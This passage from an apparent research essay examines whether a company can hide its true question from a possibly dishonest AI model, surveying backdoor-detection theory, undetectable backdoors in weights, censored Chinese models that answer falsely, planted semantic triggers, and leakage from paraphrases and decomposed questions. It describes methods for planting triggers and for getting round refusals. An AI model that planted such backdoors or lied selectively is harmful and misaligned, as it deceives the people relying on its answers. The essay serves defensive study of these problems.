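Christiano and colleagues study a related problem as a game in which the defender has to notice that an input is a trigger. The attacker picks a distribution D and an original function f from a known class. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from D. The attacker next picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. The two functions must differ at x*, but they can differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and must tell which pair it received. The defender can read the function's full description.

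The order of these steps matters. Take the class of functions that answer yes to exactly one input. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, it could choose an f that answers yes only to x* and an f* that answers yes only to some other input. Switching from f to f* would then change the answer to x* from yes to no, and the defender would see nothing unusual, because nearly every function in the class answers no to x*.

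When the trigger is chosen at random after f is fixed, the defender can relearn the function. It draws a small random sample of inputs, labels them with f, and uses only this sample to predict the answer at the suspicious input. It repeats this with new samples and compares the majority prediction with f's actual answer. Each sample contains about 1/(5ε) inputs, so by the kε bound, the chance that it includes an input where f and f* disagree is at most about one in five. The samples don't depend on the suspicious input, so they leak nothing about it.

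But a small sample has to be enough to predict the answer. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/VC. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. If this dimension is a billion, ε has to be far below one in a billion.

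For some classes of functions, the defender can do better by looking at how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree checks one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, and a random input reaches a given leaf at depth ℓ with probability 1/2^ℓ. A rare exception therefore needs a deep leaf in either the original tree or the backdoored one, and random inputs seldom reach deep leaves in trees of moderate size. The defender only has to run the tree once and flag the input if its leaf is unusually deep.

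For general programs, inspection can fail completely. In Christiano and colleagues' construction, f computes a function that looks random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker strips the key of whatever determines the answer at x*, writes the opposite answer into the program, and scrambles the program so that nobody can efficiently find the special case.

Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the target but not the distribution, and Christiano and colleagues do the reverse. The first arrangement fits a selective liar better, because the liar chooses which question to lie about. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they compare their setting with a model that behaves well only in training. Such a model's triggers would come from its architecture and training, not from chance. Relearning the model's behaviour might also reproduce the dishonesty, since a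 similar learning process created it. A random self-reduction avoids the first difficulty by turning the liar's chosen target into random queries.

### Getting help from an AI that may be lying

The game changes if the defender can consult a powerful AI, even an untrusted one. In *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI*, Westover imagines a human who wants a copy of a trusted but expensive function g, such as a person's own judgement. The AI supplies a program f meant to copy g. The human can test both functions for a while but loses access to g when f goes into use. From then on, the human must flag the one random input where f is wrong, and must not flag many others if the AI has been honest.

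The human first queries g on a random sample of inputs, and the AI proves how many functions in the class match g on the whole sample. When an input x arrives, the AI must prove that a large share of these functions agree with f at x. If it can't, the human flags x. Functions that match g on the sample are also likely to match it on a random input. So if f is wrong at x, few of them will agree with f, and the AI has almost no chance of getting a false proof accepted.

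This works for every class of polynomial-size circuits, which an efficient defender can't protect alone. But the AI has to count functions in an astronomically large class, so the theorem assumes it has unlimited computing power. The human also needs a proof from the AI for every input while f is in use. Westover leaves open how to remove these requirements and how to handle an AI that chooses the input where f fails, as a selective liar would.

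### Backdoors that nobody can detect

These defences matter more because buyers can't reliably detect a dishonest model and reject it. For years, researchers developed methods to detect new attacks, then found attacks that evaded those methods. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir broke this pattern in 2022 by proving that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Their strongest result concerned random Fourier features, a simple kind of model with a single layer of random weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) puts that backdoor into working code. The wrong answer comes from the structure of the classifier itself, so the program contains no separate step that checks for a trigger.

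Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend the result to larger networks in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, where they plant backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers of kinds in practical use. They add a faint signal to a few columns of weights in the final layers, then cover it with random noise. An attacker can then slightly change an image to make the classifier assign it to a class of the attacker's choice. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored weights from harmless weights with the same noise is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

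On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time with each of the three networks tested. Three existing detectors scored an average of 0.12 on a scale where random guessing scores 0. The backdoored classifiers were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate on normal images, which a careful buyer might notice if they knew the original's accuracy. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor only in some cases. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on neutralising backdoors without identifying them, and cite Goldwasser and colleagues' work as a theoretical start.

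Even unlimited computing power may not be enough to detect a backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) considers networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The attacker changes only how the random numbers in this layer are drawn. The resulting weights have almost the same distribution as honest ones, so no test can reliably tell them apart. But the attacker holds a secret vector that greatly changes any input it is added to, with almost no effect on the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two such different inputs with nearly the same output. The result requires the later layers to preserve distances fairly well, and it has not been shown for language models.

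*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives evidence on the other side. It studies backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of training examples, which is how most published attacks on language models work. If training on labelled examples can teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender who can inspect the model and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule through the same training.

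Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule was a cryptographically hard problem, the models didn't learn it, so both the attack and the reconstruction stayed at chance. The argument doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights or choose the function directly. It also assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, which the company lacks if the model lies about only one question.

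### How much of this applies to language models?

The methods of Goldwasser and colleagues rest on assumptions that questions in English don't satisfy. For numerical inputs, the buyer has to know how ordinary inputs are distributed and sample correlated points that each follow that distribution. A uniform distribution over a ball makes this possible. Nobody has a comparable description of all the questions a company might ask, or a way to draw a straight line from one question through another.

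The true answers to such questions are also unlikely to follow a linear function or a low-degree polynomial. Some pattern is necessary, because without one the right answers to other questions would reveal nothing about the target. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that when there is no pattern, querying a model is no better than collecting labelled examples. Nobody has shown that the correct label of a photograph is a suitable function of its pixels, so there is no matching method yet for removing the undetectable backdoors in image classifiers.

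Even if the structure were there, the model would have to be extremely accurate. Language models represent text internally as lists of thousands of numbers. If a linear function took 4,000 such numbers as input, the basic method would need a model 80,000 times as accurate as the answer the buyer wanted.

Researchers are trying to find more functions with the necessary structure. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) presents Bitween, which searches for random self-reductions automatically. It runs a given program on random values, looks for equations that connect the results, and then tries to prove them. The hard part is deciding which queries and algebraic relationships to search among. Bitween has algebraic relationships to search because the functions it studies are mathematical.

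Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and ask whether broader families of functions, common in real data, would also work. The kε bound does not depend on this structure, so it would also apply to questions in English if someone could turn one question into several others that look the same whatever the original was, and then work out the original answer from the replies.

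## Why does a paraphrase usually give the question away?

The easiest way to turn one English question into several others is to reword it. The company could ask whether the supplier's software is safe to connect to the payment system, whether connecting it would put payments at risk, or whether a careful engineer would approve it. The company could easily recover the original answer, since a yes to one version implies a yes or a no to each of the others. But the answers imply each other only because the versions share a meaning, and a model can use that meaning to recognise the target question.

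### A leak of 20 bits

Suppose one in a million of the questions a model receives asks, in some wording, whether this supplier's software is safe. A paraphrase of the target always belongs to this group. If D is now the distribution of the model's ordinary questions, adding up the inequality that defines the leakage λ over every wording in the group gives

1 ≤ 2^λ × 1/1,000,000,

so λ is at least log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. It is exactly that if the querier uses each wording as often as other people do, and larger if the querier favours unusual ones. Choosing from a thousand wordings instead of ten doesn't help, because the whole group is still only a millionth of all questions.

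A selective liar can therefore answer every question in the group falsely and lose only a millionth of its average accuracy, far too little for a realistic random test to detect. The company's paraphrases are all in the group, so if it asks 50 of them and takes the most common answer, it gets the same lie 50 times. Randomized smoothing fails against a dishonest model for the same reason.

"Is supplier A's software safe?" and "Is supplier B's software safe?" have almost no paraphrases in common, so the statistical distance between their distributions of paraphrases is close to 1, whereas perfect hiding requires a distance of 0. The model can therefore always lie about A and tell the truth about B.

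This argument assumes that a model can recognise a meaning in any wording, and that its false answers depend on the meaning rather than the wording. Both are empirical questions, and researchers have some evidence from models that already answer falsely about particular topics.

### Models that answer falsely about chosen topics

China requires AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. Many models from Chinese developers refuse questions on sensitive subjects or answer them falsely, but answer most other questions normally. That makes them useful for studying dishonesty that researchers didn't plant.

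Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, mainly studied two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models often give false answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the spiritual movement Falun Gong but occasionally give correct ones, so they evidently have at least some of the knowledge they usually withhold.

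The researchers looked for questions that produced falsehoods. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 topics. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 100, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, limiting the number from each topic, and used 10 for tuning and 90 for the test. Because a refusal scored higher than a falsehood, this favoured questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely over ones it refused to answer.

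To grade the answers, they compiled more than 1,500 true facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these topics. The models then answered each test question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash gave each answer an honesty score from 0 to 100 and checked whether it contradicted any of the facts. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, with GPT-4.1 mini for comparison:

| Method | Honesty score | Answers with a falsehood | Refusals |
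|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.8 | 36.6% | 6.4% |
| Let the model continue the user's message | 37.9 | 40.6% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tune on honest answers | 52.0 | 32.9% | 4.1% |
| Instruct the model to be honest | 52.3 | 35.2% | 4.9% |
| Write the start of the answer | 53.4 | 29.0% | 2.2% |
| Steer the internal activations | 59.5 | 24.8% | 2.2% |
| Continue a plain-text transcript | 62.9 | 16.9% | 5.2% |
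| Show 16 truthful answers first | 66.1 | 20.7% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.0 | 3.9% | 0.0% |

The 16 truthful answers, which were on unrelated subjects, raised the honesty score by 23 points. The transcript raised it by 20 points. It replaced the usual chat format with a document in which a "Chinese AI" had just dodged the question and an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer it. Steering, which adds a direction associated with truthfulness to the model's internal activations, raised the score by 17 points.

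No method removed all the falsehoods. A few of those that remained may be ordinary mistakes, since even GPT-4.1 mini contradicted a fact in 3.9% of its answers. Fine-tuning on honest answers worked best for the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, but raised its honesty score only from 17.2 to 40.2 and left falsehoods in 37% of answers. The transcript was much more effective on some larger models. It raised DeepSeek-R1-0528's score from 15.3 to 82.6 and cut the share of answers with a falsehood from 37.6% to 5.6%. Qwen3.5-397B's score rose from 27.1 to 75.6, with falsehoods left in 13.8% of answers.

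These methods leave the question visible and change only the context around it. Changing the context is often enough to weaken the censorship. Showing the model ordinary chat on random subjects also made it noticeably more honest, so much of the benefit may come from having a long conversation before the question. The developers' training seems to have taught the model to give false answers when a sensitive topic comes up in a normal chat. A model that chose its own lies might not depend on the format in this way.

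The study also gives some evidence on whether repeating a question helps. Over ten answers, the smaller model contradicted 44% of the facts more often than it stated them, and the reverse was true for only 26%. A querier who took the more common version would have been wrong about many of them. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 22% and 69%, so repetition worked better where the model lied less consistently.

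Indirect wording didn't reliably protect the questions either. Casademunt and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to prefer euphemisms and indirect references, and to name the topic only rarely. One test question asks when Li Hongzhi left China and where he settled. Li founded Falun Gong, but the question doesn't mention the movement. The researchers selected questions that the model had answered badly, so their results can't show how often indirect wording would have worked.

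### Refusing, evading and lying

Censored models may refuse, change the subject, recite an official position or state something false, and studies count these responses in different ways.

For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored but that three other models didn't treat as unsafe. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China 97.3% of the time and openly refused 2.7%. When the researchers asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had always been part of China and said nothing about the movement's history. The stock answers mix evasion, opinion and false statements, so the 97.3% figure doesn't measure how often R1 lied.

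It also doesn't show how often R1 censors sensitive questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that R1 censored. They tested that separately with 30 new questions in each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored every question in 66 categories, but only two-thirds of those about the Great Leap Forward, the Chinese economic campaign that led to a famine.

Another audit found much less censorship. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. It gave an error or a blank reply to 12 of them (1.9%). For another 72 (11.1%), its written reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. They kept topics that R1 didn't censor, which probably explains much of the difference. Their keyword test would also miss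 a false answer that stayed on topic.

Refusal is the easiest of these behaviours to count. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones 0% to 3%, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and less accurate.

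A model that refuses less isn't necessarily more honest. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared successive Qwen models on 16 Chinese-language prompts. Refusals fell from 25% for Qwen3-8B to zero for two Qwen3.5 models, while another AI's rating of how closely the answers followed the official line rose from 4.83 to 5, the maximum. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of lie detection, separates refusal from deception by labelling answers truthful, deceptive or refused, and then discarding the refusals.

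For a querier trying to get round a model's policy by rewording, a refusal is much less dangerous than a lie, because it shows that the wording failed. Liu and colleagues use this in an automated search that rewrites a refused request up to 64 times until the model helps. (The search also uses role-play and obfuscation, which go well beyond ordinary paraphrase.) They found that the models that refused most weren't the hardest to get round. A false answer gives such a search no sign that the wording failed. If the model falsely replies that the supplier's software is safe, the company has no reason to try another wording and can't tell which wording produced the truth.

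### Do the false answers follow the meaning or the words?

Language models seem to recognise sensitive topics fairly easily. Frank trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of eight models. Each probe learned to separate sensitive questions from similar harmless ones on five topics and was then tested on a sixth. At the best layer of each model, the probes were right 94% to 100% of the time. These figures are rough, because the experiment used only 48 prompts and some topics had just two test prompts. Still, they suggest that the models represent political sensitivity in general as well as particular names.

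Recognising a topic doesn't by itself make a model lie about it. The developer's training also has to connect recognition to a false or evasive answer. Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, represented the sensitive topics internally but refused none of Frank's English questions.

If a model refuses to discuss a topic, changing the tone of the question may not prevent the refusal. Frank asked about the same topics in neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative ways. Chinese models that refused a topic did so even when the question was as plain as "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only the more provocative versions. The Chinese models also gave neutral answers to similar questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shootings of student protesters at Kent State University.

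Translation is a harder test because it changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. Naseh and colleagues translated all 10,030 of their prompts into three languages. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The researchers had selected only prompts that R1 censored in English, so some of the drop would probably have appeared in any retest. Most of the censorship still carried over, perhaps because it depends on meaning or because R1's training had covered those languages too.

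Language can also make a large difference. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave Frank detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, but refused questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong when asked in Chinese. The kind of task can matter too. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when R1 summarised or translated sensitive articles, although it censored its answers to direct questions on the same subjects. Likewise, Qwen3-32B judged its own false answers fairly well, with a balanced accuracy of 86%, when Casademunt and colleagues presented them as another model's work.

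These experiments don't show how well ordinary rewording works against false answers. Measuring that would require asking the same questions directly and indirectly, without first selecting the ones the model gets wrong, and comparing how often it lies each way.

### Triggers that researchers plant

Researchers can also plant a trigger in a model and then test which inputs activate it. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes syntactic triggers, which depend on particular words or tokens, from semantic triggers, which depend on what the input is about.

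To plant a semantic trigger, an attacker can take ordinary questions about a topic, such as a politician, add an instruction to describe the politician negatively, and collect another model's answers. The attacker then trains the target model on the original questions, without the instruction, paired with the hostile answers. The trained model disparages the politician whenever the subject comes up, without a code word. In more than 1,000 evaluations, Das and colleagues found that both kinds of trigger worked and left general performance largely intact. Semantic triggers were usually better at producing negative bias, but neither kind was good at producing positive bias.

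A model may need very few examples to learn a policy like this. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 Taiwan questions that it hadn't seen in training. It scored 81.2% on a mathematics test, against 84.6% for a model trained without the censored answers, and its score on a science test rose slightly. The model had generalised beyond the exact questions in its training, though it may have relied partly on words that Taiwan questions tend to share.

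Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained models to give bad medical advice when the prompt also told them to put their response inside start and end tags, then tested rewordings of that instruction. On unrelated questions, Qwen 2.5 14B gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 21.8% of the time with the original instruction, 11.2% with a close paraphrase, 10.0% with a vaguer one, and less than 0.2% with no instruction. Rewording roughly halved the rate but left it at least 50 times as high as with no instruction.

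Saxena concludes that the model responds to meaning, but both paraphrases still named the tags. In a second experiment, he trained a model to misbehave when told to start with "it looks like a duck". It misbehaved 17.5% of the time with that phrase and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck", but every variation he tried kept the word "duck". The shared words could explain the results of either experiment.

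An attacker can avoid relying on shared words by training on many versions of the trigger. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for image generators. It defines the trigger by a subject, an action, an object and a scene, then trains on prompts that describe the same content with different words and grammar. Such training covers the kind of variation a company would produce by paraphrasing its prompt.

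### When rewording does help

Some triggers depend on surface form. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model gives the right capital of Peru even if the user suggests a wrong one, but agrees with the user if the prompt begins with a planted phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Without the phrase, its accuracy stays at about 88%. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model that switches from English to French after a particular sequence of nine Latin tokens.

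Rewriting the prompt should disarm a trigger like these if it removes the phrase, but it may not remove it. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the trigger is an emoji. A second model paraphrased the request but kept the emoji, and the backdoor still worked. Planted phrases like this set off the misbehavior whatever the question is. A model that lies about only one supplier can instead use the supplier's name or a description of its product as the trigger, which a faithful paraphrase has to preserve in some form.

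Recognition can also fail at random. Suppose the model recognises each paraphrase 30% of the time, independently of the others, and lies only when it does. If the company takes the majority answer to five paraphrases, its chance of getting the lie falls from 30% to 16%. But if the model recognises each one 60% of the time, the chance rises from 60% to 68%. The company doesn't know which case it is in, and the failures are also unlikely to be independent, since five paraphrases of one question share whatever makes that question easy or hard to recognise.

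A model that is unsure which question matters can lie about more of them. If one question in a million is about the supplier, and the model can answer one in 10,000 falsely and still score 99.99%, it can lie about 100 questions for every one about the supplier. It could therefore give false answers about anything that resembles the supplier's software. Naseh and colleagues saw a similar effect, which they had not aimed for, when adding more censored answers about Taiwan also increased censorship on other sensitive topics. To escape a policy this broad, the company would have to change its question more than a paraphrase allows.

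### Vaguer questions hide more but answer less

The company could leave out details until its question resembles many others. Suppose the supplier is called Northgate, its payment connector contains a backdoor, and the model can answer at most one question in 10,000 falsely. If questions with a given meaning make up a share p of all questions, the model can lie about all of them when p is at most 1/10,000. Above that, it can lie about at most a fraction 1/(10,000p) of them. Here are three versions of the question, with invented figures for how common each one is:

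| Question | Share of all questions | Leakage | False answers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is version 4 of Northgate's payment connector safe to install? | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 bits | 100% |
| Is a small supplier's payment connector safe to install if it updates itself remotely? | 1 in 10,000 | 13 bits | 100% |
| Is software from outside suppliers safe to install? | 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits | 10% |

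An honest answer to the Northgate question would be no. If 2% of small suppliers' self-updating connectors contain a backdoor, the honest answer to the second question is that they are usually safe, and the honest answer to the third is probably that it depends on the supplier. A company that acted on "usually safe" would install the backdoor even though the model had not lied.

The second version is particularly bad because it no longer asks about Northgate, yet the model can still get away with answering every question of this kind falsely. Making a question vaguer provides a guarantee only when questions with the same meaning make up a larger share of queries than the model can get away with answering falsely. Even the third version's 10% limit holds only if nothing else, such as the company's emails about Northgate, identifies the target.

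The company could make the question specific again by attaching Northgate's code, but the code identifies the product as surely as its name does. It could also ask several general questions and combine the answers, but whether those questions reveal their purpose is a separate problem.

Changing the details works better when the company wants help with a task than when it wants a fact. Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, and set each one in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The three versions differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the setting was China, and about equally often for the other two settings. Someone who wants a petition for Beijing can therefore ask for one for the fictional town of Kingsport and change the names afterwards.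 This doesn't work for a question about what happened in Beijing, because an answer about Kingsport wouldn't contain that information.

The company could use the same trick by asking the model for a general checklist for vetting payment connectors, then applying it to Northgate's connector without telling the model. This would hide the target well, since many companies might want such a checklist. But someone at the company would have to read the code and apply the checklist correctly, and the company turned to the model because nobody there could do this.

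## Does splitting a question into parts hide its purpose?

A paraphrase carries the whole target question, and a vaguer version may no longer answer it. Decomposition, which replaces one question with sub-questions whose answers together settle it, might avoid both problems. Suppose the querier wants to know how many people live in the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born. It can ask three simpler questions:

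1. Who was the architect of the Burj Khalifa? (Adrian Smith)
2. Where was Adrian Smith born? (Chicago)
3. What is the population of Chicago? (about 2.7 million)

None of these paraphrases the original. How much a model can infer from them depends on whether it sees all three in one conversation or only one in a fresh session.

### When one model sees every part

If all the parts are asked in one conversation, the model can infer the original question from them. Each answer appears in the next question, which links the steps, and few questions would lead anyone to look up Smith, then his birthplace, then Chicago's population.

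*Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a training method for search agents, which are language models that look things up over several steps. Researchers usually reward such agents for correct answers, which somebody has to supply. This method rewards an agent when another model can work out the original question from its searches:

1. The agent receives a question, runs searches, reads the results and writes an answer.
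2. A program deletes the answer, which often restates the question. It also replaces the names of people, places and organisations in the search queries with generic labels, but leaves the search results as they are.
3. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tries to write the original question from what remains. Its instructions tell it to give up if the evidence is too thin.
4. The agent's reward is the similarity in meaning between this guess and the original question.

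In the Burj Khalifa example, the first query would ask for the architect of an unnamed location. The search results would still mention the Burj Khalifa and Adrian Smith, so the second model could fill in the names.

The researchers trained three Qwen models this way and tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks, four of which need several steps of searching. These are the average shares of correct answers, along with those for two other kinds of reward:

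| Model | Question can be reconstructed | Answer is correct | AI judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | 60.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.6% | 64.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.2% | 64.9% | 62.4% |

Agents that learned to leave a recoverable trail answered about as well as agents trained on the correct answers. But on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of open-ended research tasks, they scored 14% higher with the 7B model and 20% higher with the 4B model.

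Leaving the names in the queries lowered the 7B model's average to 54.5%, probably because an agent could earn its reward by copying the question into a search. When the researchers showed the second model only the search results, the average was 58.4%, so the masked queries contributed something even without names. Someone who sees searches for a building's architect, then a person's birthplace, then a city's population can infer a lot about the original question.

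So a decomposition that is good enough to answer a question tends to reveal the question. A model that answers all the parts also has more information than Gemini did, because it sees the names unmasked. This evidence is indirect, though, because the benchmarks measure correct answers, not how often Gemini recovered the question. The training also encouraged the agents to leave a clear trail, so a decomposition might reveal less and still be useful.

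In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do that. They built 1,001 chains of questions, most of which draw on both a company's private documents and the public web. An observer, played by another model, sees the agent's web searches in order, but not its searches of the private documents or its answers. In one example, the agent searches the web twice for the growth in a company's online traffic in 2020. It then searches for the year in which Instagram's share of some content was 15%. Each search looks harmless, but together they suggest that the traffic grew by 15%.

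With an untrained Qwen3-4B as the agent, the observer could infer the research questions in 51% of test chains. Training the agent only to answer correctly raised this to 64% and raised the share of chains it solved from 49% to 59%. When the researchers also penalised it for leaking company facts, the observer succeeded in 24% of chains, and the agent still solved 58%. This agent ran more web searches than the untrained one but named the company in 17% of them, down from 43%. Just telling agents to be careful was less reliable, lowering the observer's success to 39% with Qwen3-4B but making no difference with StepFun-3.5-Flash.

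A set of searches can therefore be useful and still reveal much less. But the observer never saw these agents consult their private documents, whereas an AI that answers every sub-question sees all of the work.

### What a list of websites gives away

Even an observer who can't read the sub-questions may infer a good deal. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied research agents that run on the user's own computer. Encryption hides what an agent reads and types, but an internet provider can still see which domains (website names) it contacts, and when. The agents visited 70 to 140 domains per query, which gives an observer a long record to analyze.

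To recover a prompt, the researchers showed GPT-4o five lists of domains with the prompts that had produced them, then gave it a new list and asked for the missing prompt. GPT-4 graded each guess from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means "somewhat related" and 0.8 means "very similar". It gave separate scores for the user's goal (such as comparing or planning), the kind of source (such as travel agencies or health databases) and the subject. The main tests used 20 prompts:

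| What the observer sees | Goal | Kind of source | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 |
| 60% of domains | 0.765 | 0.730 | 0.520 |
| 20% of domains | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.475 |
| 10% of domains | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.395 |
| 2% of domains | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.275 |
| All domains, with one decoy prompt | 0.610 | 0.615 | 0.420 |
| All domains, with five decoy prompts | 0.565 | 0.590 | 0.395 |
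| All domains, five decoys, shuffled | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.465 |

Jeong and colleagues summarise the first row by saying that the attack recovered over 73% of the prompts' "functional and domain knowledge". This figure is a similarity score, not the share of prompts recovered. The attack was much better at inferring what kind of task the user had set than its exact subject. An observer like this might learn that a company was vetting payment software, but not that the software was Northgate's. When the attack used full web addresses instead of domain names, the subject score rose to 0.62. A model that receives the sub-questions themselves has far more information than such an observer.

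Hiding some of the domains an agent visited made little difference until most of them were hidden. An observer who saw one domain in five did almost as well as one who saw them all. The agents also visited many more sites than they needed, since the rated quality of their reports barely changed when they had only a tenth of the domains (8.54, against 8.55 with all of them). An agent could therefore reveal less by visiting fewer sites, with little loss of quality.

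For the decoy test, a language model wrote extra prompts on nearby subjects. It might pair a prompt about recognising depression in a friend with one comparing yoga and meditation for better sleep. The agent ran the real prompt and the decoys at the same time, which mixed their domains. One decoy lowered the goal score from 0.770 to 0.610, and five lowered it to 0.565. The scores went up when all the domains were shuffled, although shuffling should have made the attack harder still. With only 20 prompts, some of these differences may be chance. The decoys made the guesses worse, but the observer still got the general kind of task roughly right.

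### One part per session

Now suppose the querier sends each part to a fresh session, and the sessions, like separated oracles, can't share information. The third session receives only "What is the population of Chicago?" Students, journalists and people thinking of moving there all ask this, and nothing in it points to a skyscraper in Dubai. The first session receives the name of the building but no hint that the querier wants a population.

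Each session therefore lacks part of the target. The first two questions would have been the same if the querier had wanted the name of the city's mayor, so they don't reveal what it wants to know about the city. The third question would have been the same if the querier had started from another building by an architect born in Chicago, so it doesn't reveal which building the querier started from.

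But a model doesn't need to know the whole target to spoil the answer. Suppose it has a policy of lying about anything to do with the Burj Khalifa. In the first session, it names William F. Baker, who was actually the building's chief structural engineer. An and colleagues use the same mix-up as an example of a failed search. In the second session, the model truthfully replies that Baker was born in Fulton, Missouri, and in the third that Fulton has about 12,000 people. The one false reply leaves the querier with 12,000 instead of 2.7 million.

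Hiding the context can also cause honest mistakes. The architect Adrian Smith shares his name with an Iron Maiden guitarist who was born in London. A session that receives only "Where was Adrian Smith born?" may give the guitarist's birthplace. The querier can prevent this by writing "the architect Adrian Smith", but that reveals more about the question's purpose.

A short calculation shows how much protection the separate sessions give. Let pᵢ be the share of all questions that have the same meaning as part i, and let fᵢ be the fraction of those that the model answers falsely. The false answers to all the parts have to fit within the model's average error, ε:

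p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₖfₖ ≤ ε.

Suppose the querier words each part the way other people do, and no session can tell this querier from anyone else. The chance that at least one reply is false is then at most f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ. If p is the share of the rarest part, no pᵢ is smaller than p, so

P(wrong answer) ≤ ε/p.

When a question is split, the limit is the same as for a single question that is as common as the rarest part. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the rarest part makes up one in 1,000 of all questions, the limit is 10%. If the rarest part makes up only one in a million, there is no guarantee, however common the other parts are.

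This standard is demanding because hardly any single fact accounts for one in 1,000 of the questions people ask an AI, and Chicago's population surely doesn't. A model that planned ahead could work out that the Burj Khalifa question leads to Chicago, then give everyone a false figure for the city's population with almost no effect on its average error. In practice, the lie would soon be discovered, because many people know roughly how big Chicago is or can look it up. Lies about obscure facts are the hardest to catch, and those are the facts a querier is most likely to need help with.

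Separate sessions can also share clues about who is asking. In a second experiment, Jeong and colleagues took fictional users from a dataset that lists 32 traits for each, such as employment status and religion. They had an agent run searches for each user over seven sessions. An observer who could link the sessions inferred up to 19 of a user's traits with high accuracy from the domains alone. A model that could recognise the company from its account or writing style could suspect that a sub-question mattered without seeing the others.

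If one party does collect all the parts, it can learn much more than any single part reveals. In *PrivMeSA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a hospital's local model that consults separate instances of a remote model about test results, diagnoses and whether to admit a patient. Facts such as age, sex, vital signs and symptoms don't identify a patient on their own, but in one example, the combined facts from an ordinary series of consultations narrowed a registry of 205,504 patients down to nine. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes the general point that limiting what each agent reveals doesn't by itself limit what a chain of agents reveals.

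*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found no such effect when it pooled what two agents had seen. In 172,949 pairs where neither agent had a given secret, it couldn't confirm any case in which the pair revealed it. But the test combined whatever the two agents happened to have seen, whereas the parts of a decomposition have to fit together to answer the question.

### When every part names the subject

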